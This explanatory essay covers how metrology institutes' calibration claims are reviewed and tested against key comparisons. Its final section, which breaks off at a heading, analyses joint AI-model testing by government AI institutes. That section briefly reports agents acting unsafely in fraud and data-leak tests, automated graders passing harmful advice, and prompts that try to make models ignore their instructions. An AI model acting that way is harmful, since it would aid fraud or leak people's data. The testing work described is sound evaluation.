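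A comparison at the zinc point, for instance, tests whether an institute can produce the right temperature in its own furnace and cell. A good result directly supports its calibrations of zinc cells, and of platinum thermometers at that temperature. Suppose the institute also calibrates thermocouples by heating them next to one of those thermometers, and claims an uncertainty of 0.5 °C. The zinc result shows that the thermometer is right, but the institute needs other evidence that the thermocouple was at the same temperature and that its wires were uniform.

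A bad result likewise affects only some claims. An error of 2.5 mK at the zinc point would be serious for a claimed uncertainty of 0.9 mK, but it is only one two-hundredth of the uncertainty claimed for the thermocouples.

The Consultative Committees give guidance on these questions, but reviewers still have to interpret it. At the thermometry meeting in May 2026, the African organization said that reviewers in different regions sometimes read the same protocol differently, and the others agreed that they needed to harmonise their reviews. The length committee has introduced broader, "flexible scope" claims, as BIPM's *WG-MRA Guidance Document GD-5* explains. The committee's working group approved the first such category in 2019, for standards of one-dimensional, point-to-point dimensions. Broader claims mean fewer entries to maintain, but reviewers have to judge more services from the same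 evidence.

### From the institute to publication

A new claim goes through the following steps on the KCDB's web platform:

1. A "writer" at the institute enters the claim and the supporting evidence.
2. The institute's regional organization reviews it, with no fixed deadline. The chair for the technical field must accept the claim, and the chair for quality systems must confirm that the institute's system covers it.
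3. The other regions have three weeks to say whether they will review the claim, plus an automatic extension of three weeks. Each reviewing region sets its own deadline and loses its right to review if it misses it.
4. If all the reviewing regions accept the claim, the BIPM publishes it. If any of them asks for changes, the writer revises the claim and the regions vote on the new version. One negative vote blocks it.

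If the documents don't settle a question, reviewers can ask to visit the institute, which normally pays their travel costs. The institute may refuse the visit or object to a particular reviewer, but a new claim then has to wait until they agree. The JCRB handles any remaining disagreements and can ask the CIPM to arbitrate.

Disagreements between regions once held up whole fields. Terry Quinn, the BIPM's director, reported in its *Activities of the Joint Committee of the Regional Metrology Organizations* (2003) that the regions had approved some 14,000 claims but none in thermometry. For many years the regions also reviewed claims in batches, so one difficult claim could delay the rest of its batch. They now review claims individually, and Picard and colleagues found that the median time for the inter-regional stage fell from 140 days in 2004–2019 to 63 days in 2021.

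Bojkovski presented twelve-month statistics in which the Asia-Pacific organization had reviewed 87% of the claims it received from other regions, while the Inter-American organization had reviewed 34% and had not replied to 716 of 1,242 requests. Delegates to the JCRB had objected in 2023 that such figures can mislead, because some Consultative Committees divide the reviews among the regions. Even so, a published claim may have had far fewer reviewers than the formal procedure suggests.

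Claims can also skip a stage of review. The Inter-American organization reported that some of its thermometry claims had gone to the other regions without a proper regional review, because the person who wrote them was the former regional chair. In 2023 the JCRB discussed 183 claims, mostly in electricity, that might have skipped the inter-regional stage. A delegate explained that the electricity committee's working group chair could approve minor changes and increased uncertainties alone, while new claims and reduced uncertainties still went to the regions. The JCRB's chairman accepted the need for efficiency but asked for the monitoring to continue.

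Politics has also affected reviews. In the 2025 cycle, European institutes declined to review chemistry claims from Russia and Belarus, which affected 70 claims. The chemistry committee requires three regions or reviewers for each claim, so it found more experts with help from the European and Inter-American chairs. BIPM reported no serious disruption.

### Testing a claim against a result

CCT-K9, a recent thermometry comparison, included the freezing point of zinc. VSL's result was 2.53 mK above the reference value, with an expanded uncertainty of 1.04 mK. Its published claim was 0.9 mK.

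If the claim is right, VSL's own error should be smaller than 0.9 mK about 95% of the time. The deviation may be larger, because the reference value and the travelling standard have uncertainties too. A lenient test combines the claimed uncertainty with the full uncertainty of the deviation:

√(0.9² + 1.04²) = 1.38 mK

This test is lenient because the 1.04 mK already includes VSL's own measurement uncertainty, so the test counts it twice. VSL's deviation is still almost twice the limit, so the result contradicts the claim. To pass, VSL would have to claim an uncertainty of at least √(2.53² − 1.04²) = 2.3 mK.

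The table applies the same test to some of the other institutes, using the figures that Bojkovski presented.

| Institute | Deviation (mK) | Claimed uncertainty (mK) | Limit for the deviation (mK) | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSL (Netherlands) | +2.53 ± 1.04 | 0.90 | 1.38 | No |
| NPL (UK) | −1.78 ± 0.64 | 0.90 | 1.10 | No |
| NMIA (Australia) | −1.07 ± 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.81 | No |
| PTB (Germany) | +1.69 ± 1.23 | 1.30 | 1.79 | Narrowly |
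| NIST (US) | +0.02 ± 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.71 | Yes |

Three of the eleven institutes with a published claim fail the test. PTB's deviation is larger than its claimed uncertainty, and it passes only because the test is lenient. NIST's result is almost exactly at the reference value, but the comparison can't confirm an uncertainty claim as small as 0.37 mK, because an error of 0.5 mK could easily have gone unnoticed.

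The regional organizations arranged additional comparisons and looked for the causes of the differences. In May 2026 they concluded that this work confirmed the existing claims, even though some of the CCT-K9 results were "problematic". They may be right, because a fault in one comparison measurement need not affect the institute's normal service. But Bojkovski's slides give the conclusion without the new measurements. A customer who sees a deviation of 2.53 mK and a claim of 0.9 mK needs those measurements to understand why the claim is still accepted.

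### When a result contradicts a claim

The institute is primarily responsible for correcting its own claim. If it notices a contradiction after Draft B is approved, it must tell its regional organization. If the pilot or another participant notices one, the pilot writes to the institute and sends copies to the regional organization, the Consultative Committee and the JCRB's executive secretary. The regional organization must send them a plan to correct the problem within ninety days.

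The institute can increase its claimed uncertainty, find and remove the cause of the discrepancy, or withdraw the claim temporarily or permanently. An increase needs only the approval of the regional chair, who checks that the new figure is large enough, but a decrease needs the full review, as if the claim were new. VSL could therefore have raised its claimed uncertainty from 0.9 mK to 2.3 mK fairly quickly, but to return to 0.9 mK it would have had to repeat the reviews by its own region and the other regions.

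If the plan hasn't solved the problem within six months of its detection, the regional organization must ask the JCRB's executive secretary to "grey out" the claim. The name is misleading, as Henson remarks, because the entry disappears from the public website. It stays in the database for five years and is then deleted unless it has been reinstated. For reinstatement, the institute must show that it has identified and solved the problem, and its region must check that the claim meets the usual criteria. The NIST thermometer entry would reach the five-year limit in December 2028 if its last update was made on the date of its withdrawal.

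The six months for correcting a claim start only when someone detects the problem. An institute that measures early in a photometry comparison may wait more than two years for Draft B. If the correction then takes six months, its customers could rely on a wrong claim for almost three years. The institute could shorten that time by acting as soon as it sees its result in Draft A.

Old evidence is harder to deal with than a contradictory result. BIPM counted 1,492 chemistry claims approved before 2015. The chemistry working group can advise institutes to update or withdraw these claims, but it has no formal way to make them do so, and only the institutes' writers can grey out a claim on the platform. The gas analysis group archives comparisons after 15 years so that they can't support claims indefinitely. The chemistry working group has also discussed letting people formally challenge a claim,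 as a database for laboratory medicine already does.

### How often institutes withdraw claims

The number of greyed-out claims rose from 475 in August 2020 to 513 in March 2021 (Picard and Maniguet, 2021, *KCDB Report to the JCRB*). It then fell to 445 by August 2021, equal to 1.7% of the number of published claims. In thermometry, the 33 greyed-out claims in May 2026 were equal to about 1% of the 3,126 published ones. These figures count the claims that were greyed out on a given date, not the institutes that withdrew during the year.

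Many of the withdrawals were probably unrelated to failed comparisons. *BIPM KCDB Office Report to the JCRB* (Picard and Maniguet, 2019) records 23 claims from Montenegro withdrawn on a single day, 18 of them in thermometry. Seven Finnish claims on Bojkovski's list, ranging from thermocouples to radiation thermometers, also share one date. One bad comparison result is unlikely to affect so many different services at once. A lapsed quality review or a laboratory closure would be a more likely explanation.

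In 2023, the Asia-Pacific organization's technical chairs learned that two institutes had no record of an approved peer review in the previous five years. The organization then asked all its institutes when experts had last reviewed their claims, and found two more that had broken the rules. By September, 109 of the region's claims were greyed out, the organization had asked the BIPM to grey out another 31, and 466 were being greyed out or revised. The BIPM report doesn't say how many of these belonged to the four institutes.

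Until then, the institutes' claims had remained in the public database without one of the three supports. The organization began changing its procedures to detect such lapses sooner. The case suggests that a low withdrawal rate is only weak evidence that the remaining claims are sound. The zinc results suggest the same, since three claims failed even a lenient test and the regions left all of them in place.

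### Who relies on the entries

The institutes are the largest group of visitors to the database, followed by outside users, notably calibration and testing laboratories. Henson reported about 11,000 visits a month in 2015. Some institutes use the database to find a source of traceability or compare their capabilities with others'. In many countries, regulators ask the national institute for advice instead of searching the database themselves, so some of the institutes' visits serve regulators indirectly.

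Accreditation bodies use the KCDB more formally. In 2013 their association, ILAC, included it as a source of internationally accepted measurements in its traceability policy, which applied to about 49,000 accredited laboratories. An assessor can use the database to check a laboratory's uncertainty against that of the institute that calibrated its standards. If the laboratory claims an uncertainty of 1 Pa but the institute claims 2 Pa, the laboratory has probably left something out of its uncertainty budget.

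The Korean institute, KRISS, has published examples of how recognition can save customers money. In one, a Korean manufacturer was building two offshore oil platforms for use in Russia, with about 10,000 measuring instruments under Russian state control. The rules required traceability to Russia's national standards. The Russian institute VNIIMS cited both countries' participation in the arrangement to justify calibration in Korea, which saved 16 million dollars. KRISS reported savings of 11 million dollars on a similar project for a company operating in the United States. Both figures are KRISS's estimates of the value of its own work.

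The CIPM MRA does not bind regulators, so VNIIMS had to make the case for calibration in Korea. Recognition also does not extend to the German altimeter gauge's own certificate. PTB's CMC does not cover that certificate, which also depends on the commercial laboratory's accreditation.

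## What does the arrangement cost, and what did the 2015 review change?

The institutes do most of the work behind a recognised certificate. Henson notes that their directors provide most of the resources, but gives no total cost. The number of comparisons and claims roughly indicates the workload.

| Date | Participating institutes and organizations | Key comparisons | Supplementary comparisons | CMCs |
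|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1999 | 40 | about 70 planned | – | – |
| May 2004 | – | 470 | – | over 17,000 |
| Late 2009 | – | 664 | 218 | over 21,000 |
| Spring 2015 | 250 | 898 | 421 | 23,969 |
| December 2025 | 258 | 1,259 | 751 | 26,157 |
| November 2026 | 262 | 1,290 | 786 | 26,448 |

The figures for 2004 to 2015 come from Henson, those for December 2025 from a BIPM progress report, and the latest from the database's front page, BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities*. The institute totals include institutes that the signatories designated to hold particular national standards.

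The number of claims grew by about 40% between 2004 and 2015 but by only 10% in the following eleven years. The number of new comparisons fell from about 81 a year between 2009 and 2015 to about 65 a year since.

### Why the workload stayed high

The directors of the large institutes had expected a lot of work in the first few years and less afterwards. Henson explains that they had not foreseen how far the arrangement would expand. Chemistry and other new fields needed their own comparisons, new institutes wanted to prove their competence, and established ones kept adding services. Institutes also had to repeat the early comparisons as they got old. From 2003 the institutes registered about 40 new key comparisons a year, with only a slight fall shortly before 2015.

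A few leading institutes did a disproportionate share of this work. Their staff piloted comparisons, examined other institutes' quality systems and reviewed claims from abroad. The JCRB's executive secretary, too, has always been on loan from a national institute, usually for two years.

The two-stage review of claims added to the workload, because experts from several regions often checked claims that the institute's own region had already accepted. In May 2026, Bojkovski reported 3,565 completed inter-regional reviews in twelve months. BIPM published 1,425 claims in 2025, so each claim had roughly two or three outside reviews.

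These statistics also suggest that the regions now share the reviewing more widely. The African organization, whose members held less than 2% of all claims in 2015, completed 898 reviews, more than any other region. The European organization completed 648. No region reviews its own claims in this stage, so Europe, which had 45% of the claims in 2015, has fewer to review. The counts don't show how long each review took.

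In 2011 the CGPM raised the minimum subscription for Associates from a tenth to a fifth of a full member's, and set further increases for Associates that used the arrangement extensively but chose not to become members. Between 2015 and 2025 the number of member states in the arrangement rose from 53 to 64, while the number of Associates fell from 41 to 36. The higher subscriptions may have been one reason.

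### From a resolution to nine recommendations

At a symposium for the arrangement's tenth anniversary in 2009, metrologists doubted that the institutes could sustain the workload. A JCRB workshop in March 2013 made the review of claims somewhat more efficient but left its scope unchanged. That October, directors and government representatives met and concluded that the arrangement needed a deeper review.

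The CGPM made this official in November 2014, in a resolution that invited the CIPM to set up a working group under the CIPM president. At a workshop on 13 and 14 October 2015, participants chose the group's members and drew up nine questions for it. CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016) records the workshop's main conclusions. The total effort "should not rise above the present levels" and should fall where possible, more institutes should share it, and the arrangement should keep its high standards. Reducing the number of comparisons was not to be a goal in itself.

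The working group met at the BIPM on 14 and 15 March 2016, with members from every region and from large, medium and small institutes. Its final report, dated 23 August, made nine recommendations with 28 parts.

The working group proposed the present cap on participation in worldwide comparisons, typically three institutes per region when they measure the standard one after another. The organisers should choose these institutes for their uncertainty, their location and their willingness to coordinate the regional comparison that follows. Sending one resistor to all 42 institutes in the 10-megaohm family, at a month each, would have taken three and a half years. But smaller comparisons leave more institutes dependent on a link, which can add considerable uncertainty, as it did for the European resistance results.

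The Consultative Committees should interpret each result as broadly as is reasonable when deciding which claims it supports. Otherwise, every new service would need its own comparison.

**Representative claims.** The working group wanted claims to represent what an institute can do instead of listing every service. For example, an institute that calibrates resistors of 12 values at three temperatures could publish one entry with a table of uncertainties instead of 36 entries. The working group also wanted institutes to judge their success by the share of their services covered by claims, because counting claims rewards institutes for splitting them up.

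**Risk-based review.** Each committee should weigh the harm a wrong entry could do against the time and cost of a full review. Where the risk is low enough, it could reduce or skip the inter-regional review. The chemistry committee had already decided in April 2016 to keep its full inter-regional review because some regions still lacked the necessary experts, particularly in biology.

The group wanted a new database with better search tools, and asked the BIPM to look into whether the whole review of claims could be handled online.

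The BIPM and the regions should provide newer institutes with standard methods, templates and training, and experienced institutes should mentor them. The newer institutes would first take part in comparisons and later pilot them. This would also help the large institutes, which needed others to take over some of the piloting.

The remaining recommendations were that the JCRB use its authority more fully, that claim templates in chemistry and radiation be improved, and that the radiation committee rationalise its comparisons, for example by grouping radioactive substances by measurement technique.

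### What changed after the review

Henson and Guliyeva, two BIPM staff members, describe the implementation in *Review of the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA*, a form submitted to an OECD-led project on international rulemaking. They report that most of the work was complete by the end of 2018. The new database, KCDB 2.0, followed on 29 October 2019. It put drafting, review and publication on one platform, so nobody had to copy data between systems by hand. The first claim to go through the whole process on the platform was published on 2 April 2020.

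The BIPM also merged the arrangement's rules into six documents, three of policy and three of guidelines, including the 2021 guidelines on comparisons. BIPM's *CIPM MRA* (2022), a poster for the CGPM, reports that the median review now took less than 100 days and that delays in completing key comparisons had halved. For the first chemistry claims on the new platform, BIPM (2021) put the time from submission for inter-regional review to publication at 60 days. ILAC's *NEWS on the BIPM key comparison database* reports that the average delay between submission and publication had halved.

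Much of the improvement probably came from ending the batch reviews. Suppose reviewers settle nine claims in 60 days and a tenth in 200. A batch review would delay all ten until day 200. Separate reviews would let nine appear after 60 days, reducing the median from 200 days to 60 even though the reviewers did the same work.

The medians also leave out claims still waiting. In March 2026, 145 claims had been waiting more than six months for their institutes to revise them. In many cases, the person responsible did not know that the reviewers had sent the claim back. Thermometry cut its backlog of these claims from 32 at the start of February to two by the end of April, which suggests that many such delays are easy to fix.

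Delays in comparisons are harder to fix. In May 2026, about 100 comparisons (5% of the total) were still unfinished after more than five years, although the JCRB had been working on the problem since 2015. One thermometry comparison, CCT-K1.1, began in 2006 and was still at Draft A. The person writing its report expected to retire in September 2026 and warned that the comparison might then have to be abandoned. Another thermometry comparison, CCT-K7.2021, took about two years from its first measurements in 2021 to its published report. By the time Yamazawa summarised an earlier follow-up of old comparisons, committees had approved 20 and abandoned seven.

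BIPM's *Annual Review 2025* says the number of claims is largely stable because broader claims have offset new ones. The 2015 review of the arrangement can't be the only cause. Growth had already levelled off in March 2013, and the European organization had begun replacing long lists of electrical claims with uncertainty tables in 2004. In chemistry, BIPM (2026) found that some institutes had replaced several claims with a few broader ones, while many others kept adding more. The number of chemistry claims rose by 14% between March 2015 and March 2026, compared with 9% in the other fields.

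Merging claims can also make them harder to interpret. The thermometry group discussed putting all thermocouples into one category, but concluded that fewer categories could make the entries ambiguous.

It is unclear whether the reform contained the total effort, as the workshop intended. Henson and Guliyeva describe its evaluation as "largely qualitative so far", and the later BIPM figures cover speed and volume, not staff time. The BIPM also reports a record number of new comparisons in 2025, most of them regional and supplementary. The reform may therefore have moved some of the work from the Consultative Committees to the regions.

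### Does lighter review mean weaker review?

Reviewing according to risk saves time, but it may let more mistakes through. How many more depends on which reviews are dropped, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new claims are wrong and each review catches 80% of the errors that reach it. The regional review leaves ten wrong claims. Review by one outside region reduces these to two, and review by a second reduces them to 0.4 on average. Dropping the second outside review therefore lets through fewer than two more mistakes per 1,000 claims, but dropping both lets through almost ten more.

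This assumes that reviewers overlook different things. If they all overlook the same things, additional reviews help less, and only a comparison is likely to reveal the error.

Outside reviewers still find things to question. Yamazawa's statistics from June 2025 list 1,529 comments from the inter-regional stage, of which 576 were technical and 562 editorial. Thermometry accounted for 359 of the technical comments, while photometry had none. Some of these comments may have been trivial or mistaken, but the numbers are a reason to keep at least one outside review in fields like thermometry. They also support the working group's view that some fields need more review than others.

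The stronger evidence for the objection concerns claims that nobody chose to exempt. Yamazawa reported that some claims were passing the inter-regional stage even though no region had offered to review them by the end of the automatic extension. Others were passing because no region had voted. A committee considers the risk before it exempts a low-risk claim, but a claim that passes because nobody replied could just as easily be high-risk.

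Even under the lighter process, an institute needs comparison results or other accepted evidence, an approved quality system and a regional review. Some committees also check claims after publication. According to BIPM's *CCQM Workshop on Support and Review of CMCs* (2026), the chemistry committee re-reviews some older claims every year. Until 2025 it gave priority to the categories with the most claims from before 2010. This seems a good use of the time saved on new claims, because a claim that was sound when approved can become outdated.

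In thermometry, for example, Bojkovski's group asked whether results from CCT-K2, now 25 years old, can still support an institute's claims. The group suggested recording whether the institute still has the same equipment, staff and premises, and how many of the relevant calibrations it has performed. The European organization has also proposed that the database show when later comparisons confirm a claim. In 2025 the JCRB asked for a plan to make such checks more visible.

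### What the savings estimates are worth

The evidence that the arrangement improves measurement is fairly good. Comparisons have uncovered faults the institutes had missed, such as PTB's error in analysing its silicon spheres. About 70,000 accredited laboratories now depend on the system, according to Henson and Guliyeva.

The evidence on savings is much weaker. KPMG estimated from a survey that a signatory saves 75,000 euros per partner. With 97 partners, the number in 2015, that would come to 7.3 million euros. But most pairs of institutes would probably never have made a bilateral agreement, so they gained new recognition rather than saving money.

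The Korean institute's examples are more concrete. Besides the two offshore projects, KRISS described a Mexican car parts manufacturer whose measurements were traceable through Korea and which saved 5 million dollars when supplying a customer in India. Henson repeats the three figures without explaining how KRISS calculated them. The 16 million dollars for the Russian platforms is 1,600 dollars for each of the 10,000 instruments, but it is unclear whether this covers calibration fees, transport or the cost of delay. KRISS also had an incentive to choose its best cases. The examples show that recognition can save a company a lot of money, but not how often it does.

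Claims about trade as a whole are often not backed by measurements. Salzenstein and colleagues, for example, state that mutual recognition makes international trade easier, but don't estimate by how much. One way to test this would be to compare goods that need a lot of calibration, such as aircraft parts, with goods that need little. If the arrangement helps, trade in the first group should grow faster once both countries' institutes have recognised claims.

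Such a study would still have trouble separating the arrangement's effects from those of other changes. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade came into force in 1995, and accreditation spread in the same period. Countries with growing exports may also be more likely to invest in their metrology institutes, so trade growth could lead to recognition rather than result from it. Comparing countries that joined on different dates would help, but there are now few outsiders to compare them with, because participating countries account for about 98% of the world's GDP.

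## What happened when government AI institutes tested the same models?

Government AI institutes began comparing test results in 2024. In November of that year, nine countries and the European Union set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. At a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, hosted by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator.

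The network has published three joint exercises. Each time, the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test models together, and they treated the scores as secondary.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually with reference answers. The *prompt* is the text a tester gives the model, including the question and any instructions or worked examples. The *scoring rule* turns the model's response into a mark, for instance by picking out the final number and comparing it with the right answer.

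### The pilot of November 2024

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported the results. All three used two English benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension, including questions that the text doesn't answer). Only the US institute ran MMMLU, a test in fourteen languages. On that test, the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

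For GSM8K, each institute showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, but the first scores still differed by more than five percentage points. The institutes then shared their code and the model's responses, and traced the differences to two settings. One was how the software extracted the answer from the response. For example, if the model writes "1,250" and the software stops reading at the comma, the software marks a correct answer wrong. The other was the limit on the response's length in tokens (words or parts of words). A low limit can cut the model off before it reaches its answer.

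After the debugging, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score, %) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

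The F1 score gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the reference answer. On SQuAD2.0, the institutes used different prompts to see how much the prompt mattered. The US institute had also spent extra time optimising its instructions for this benchmark.

### Calculating degrees of equivalence

To compare the institutes as if they were metrology laboratories, one has to know what the ± means. Neither the web version of the report nor the US edition, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, defines it. But the figures can be checked. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of the score is:

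u = √(p(1 − p)/n)

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the standard error of the US score is √(0.964 × 0.036/1,319) = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points. The same formula gives 0.6 for the UK score. For the 11,873 questions in SQuAD2.0's public evaluation set, it gives 0.3 for the US and 0.4 for the UK, though these are upper limits because of the partial credit. All four figures match the published ones. The published figures would be about twice as large if they were 95% intervals, so the ± is almost certainly one standard error, which is equivalent to a standard uncertainty.

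The pairwise degree of equivalence between the US and the UK on GSM8K is 96.4 − 94.8 = 1.6 points, with an expanded uncertainty of 2√(0.5² + 0.6²) = 1.6 points. On SQuAD2.0 it is 9.4 ± 1.0 points.

Singapore reported no uncertainty for its scores, so under the rules for key comparisons the pilot institute would have left them out of the draft report. The formula gives Singapore a standard error of 0.8 points for its first GSM8K score, 0.5 for the corrected one and 0.4 for SQuAD2.0. The table uses these estimates and is based on the assumption that the debugging did not change the UK and US scores.

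| Pair | GSM8K before debugging | GSM8K after debugging | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US − UK | 1.6 ± 1.6 | 1.6 ± 1.6 | 9.4 ± 1.0 |
| US − Singapore | 6.5 ± 1.9 | 0.2 ± 1.5 | 5.2 ± 1.0 |
| Singapore − UK | −4.9 ± 2.0 | 1.4 ± 1.6 | 4.2 ± 1.1 |

On GSM8K, debugging reduced chi-squared for the three institutes from about 45 to 4.7, below the limit of 5.99, so their results now pass the consistency test. On SQuAD2.0, the results of every pair of institutes disagree.

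### What the ± leaves out

The formula covers only the chance variation from which questions are in the benchmark. It leaves out the effects of the prompt, the answer extraction and the length limit, which caused the differences in the pilot. Singapore's first GSM8K score was 6.3 points too low if the corrected score is right, and a standard error of 0.8 points would not have shown an error that large. The three SQuAD2.0 scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, more than ten times their standard errors.

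The copies of the model may also differ. Some hosts save memory by storing a model's parameters with fewer digits, called quantisation, which can change its answers. According to the network's later guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Responses can vary even when the *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness, is zero, because hosts process requests in batches.

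The ± also includes error from the choice of questions, which was the same for every institute. If GSM8K happens to contain unusually easy questions, all their scores rise. This error largely cancels when one score is subtracted from another, as a shared calibration error does between two laboratories. The expanded uncertainty of 1.6 points for the US and UK therefore probably overstates how much the choice of questions affects the difference between their scores.

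The correct uncertainty depends on how many questions the model got right at one institute and wrong at the other. The US score is about 21 questions higher than the UK's. If the model got 30 questions right only in the US test and 9 right only in the UK test, the standard error of the difference would be about √39/1,319, or 0.5 points, and the degree of equivalence would be 1.6 ± 0.9 points. The two institutes would then clearly disagree. If their errors were unrelated, about 111 questions would have different results at the two institutes, and the uncertainty would be 1.6 points as before. The institutes could count the questions with different results from the logs they shared, but they didn't publish that number.

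Institutes could also define the measurand as the model's score on exactly these 1,319 questions, with a given prompt and scoring rule. The choice of questions then adds no uncertainty. Two institutes that follow the same instructions should get almost the same score, and any remaining difference comes from the software, the host or the model's randomness. This definition seems better for comparing institutes, while the published ± is more useful for estimating how well the model does school mathematics in general.

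The SQuAD2.0 results raise a different problem with the measurand. If the institutes wanted the model's score with the best prompt, the UK and Singapore scores were too low, and the US score may have been too. If they wanted its score with basic instructions, the US institute measured something else. The UK and Singapore both used basic instructions but differed by 4.2 points, perhaps because only Singapore gave the model examples. The 9.4-point difference therefore doesn't show that any institute made a mistake.

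Singapore changed its GSM8K score after the institutes had seen each other's results, which the rules for key comparisons normally forbid. The new score is probably right, since the institutes found specific faults in the settings. But they looked for faults because the scores disagreed, so the final agreement between the US and Singapore is weak evidence that either institute could get the right score alone.

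The institutes published Singapore's first score next to the corrected one. Finding such faults was a purpose of the exercise, which metrologists would call a pilot study. In response, the institutes sensibly discussed registering their methods before future tests. They also acknowledged that both English benchmarks were probably too easy to separate strong models. On GSM8K, this also makes the institutes' agreement less impressive, because their scores have little room to differ when a model gets only about 50 questions wrong.

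### February 2025: ten languages

The second exercise tested whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore then ran two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in all ten languages.

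The other institutes mostly translated prompts and graded the responses Singapore sent them. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. These repeat runs came closest to a key comparison, but the report's main text doesn't show the two institutes' scores alongside Singapore's. Singapore checked its consistency with three runs in English and two in Japanese, judged them similar enough, and based the results on a single run per language.

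A third AI model graded every response before people did. On average, human graders found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The human and automated grades differed most often in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the remaining four languages, they differed in no more than 5% of cases.

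In the Japanese results, the choice of grader changed one model's score by about 10 points. The human graders rejected 81 of the model's 400 responses to the prompts on privacy, crime and intellectual property, giving a score of about 80%. The automated grader rejected 41, giving a score of about 90%. With 400 responses, the standard error from the choice of questions is only about 2 points. A common mistake of the automated grader was to accept harmful advice because it came with a warning.

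The true disagreement may have been larger. Japan's team noted that the human graders could see the automated grades, which may have influenced them, and recommended blind grading in future.

People also disagreed with each other. Four Korean reviewers differed significantly in several cases, and some changed their minds when they looked again. Canada's team graded the Cantonese responses by Canadian law, under which the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in 2016, so a prompt meant to invite a copyright violation no longer did. Translation could also change a test item, much as a travelling standard might change in transit. In one Malay prompt, the English word "forge", for handwriting, became a neutral word for "copy". Still, Vij and colleagues attributed more than 80% of the mismatches between English and non-English grades to real differences between the responses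 rather than to the graders.

A smaller cybersecurity strand tested Mistral Large on two benchmarks, the public Cybench and an internal French one. Japan and South Korea translated the tasks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports totals of 800 samples for Cybench and 130,000 for the French benchmark, with ten attempts at each item. This time the institutes agreed on the prompts beforehand, which saved them time in the review. The UK ran all the tests, so the results allow comparisons between languages but not between institutes.

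### July 2025: agents

The third exercise covered *agents*, AI models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) dates the exercise's publication to the network's July 2025 meeting in Vancouver. The full account, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), lists nine participating members, and the US is not among them.

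In one strand, Singapore tested two agents in nine languages for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, using 156 tasks per language and simulated tools. One agent behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average and the other in 23%. With only 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a standard error of 4 points, so small differences between languages could be due to chance. France and South Korea also ran tests, but used other models or settings, so they didn't repeat Singapore's measurement.

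Even the calculation of a score could vary. For the same agent in English, Canada's team gave a pass rate of 57.1% and France's gave 60%. France may have left out responses that nobody could grade. If it left out eight, 89 passes would be 57.1% of all 156 tasks and 60.1% of the remaining 148.

Two AI models graded the agents, and this time the organisers kept their grades off the human graders' main sheet. The human grades differed from one model's in 15% to 36% of cases and from the other's in 23% to 41%, depending on the language. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, gives averages of about 23% and 28%. Some of the increase since February may come from keeping the automated grades off the main sheet, but the models and tasks had also changed, and an agent's long series of actions is harder to judge than a single answer. In one task, the automated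 graders classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia all tested two downloadable models, called E and F, on the 40 tasks of Cybench and the 79 of another benchmark, Intercode. They first ran a common baseline, with ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each institute then varied different settings.

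At a temperature of 1.0, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%. Doubling the token limit hardly helped. Removing a tool or changing the prompt had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis, although the prompt had a large effect in the pilot. But the random variation was considerable. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others.

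The results section pools the data instead of giving each institute's baseline score, which makes the other findings harder to interpret. For example, if one institute ran all the tests at high temperature, a fault in its set-up would look like an effect of temperature. Separate baseline scores would help rule that out, and the institutes presumably have them.

Faults in the tasks would affect every institute. On Intercode, a keyword search found signs of problems with the computing environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. All three institutes could agree on a score that such a mistake had lowered, just as the pressure laboratories could all share an error in the density of mercury.

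The report is also inconsistent about temperature. In the detailed results, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's changed little. The list of key findings attributes the decline to Model F, and UK AISI's summary repeats this. Someone probably swapped the labels. The participants in a key comparison check Draft A partly to catch such mistakes.

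### Who ran the models

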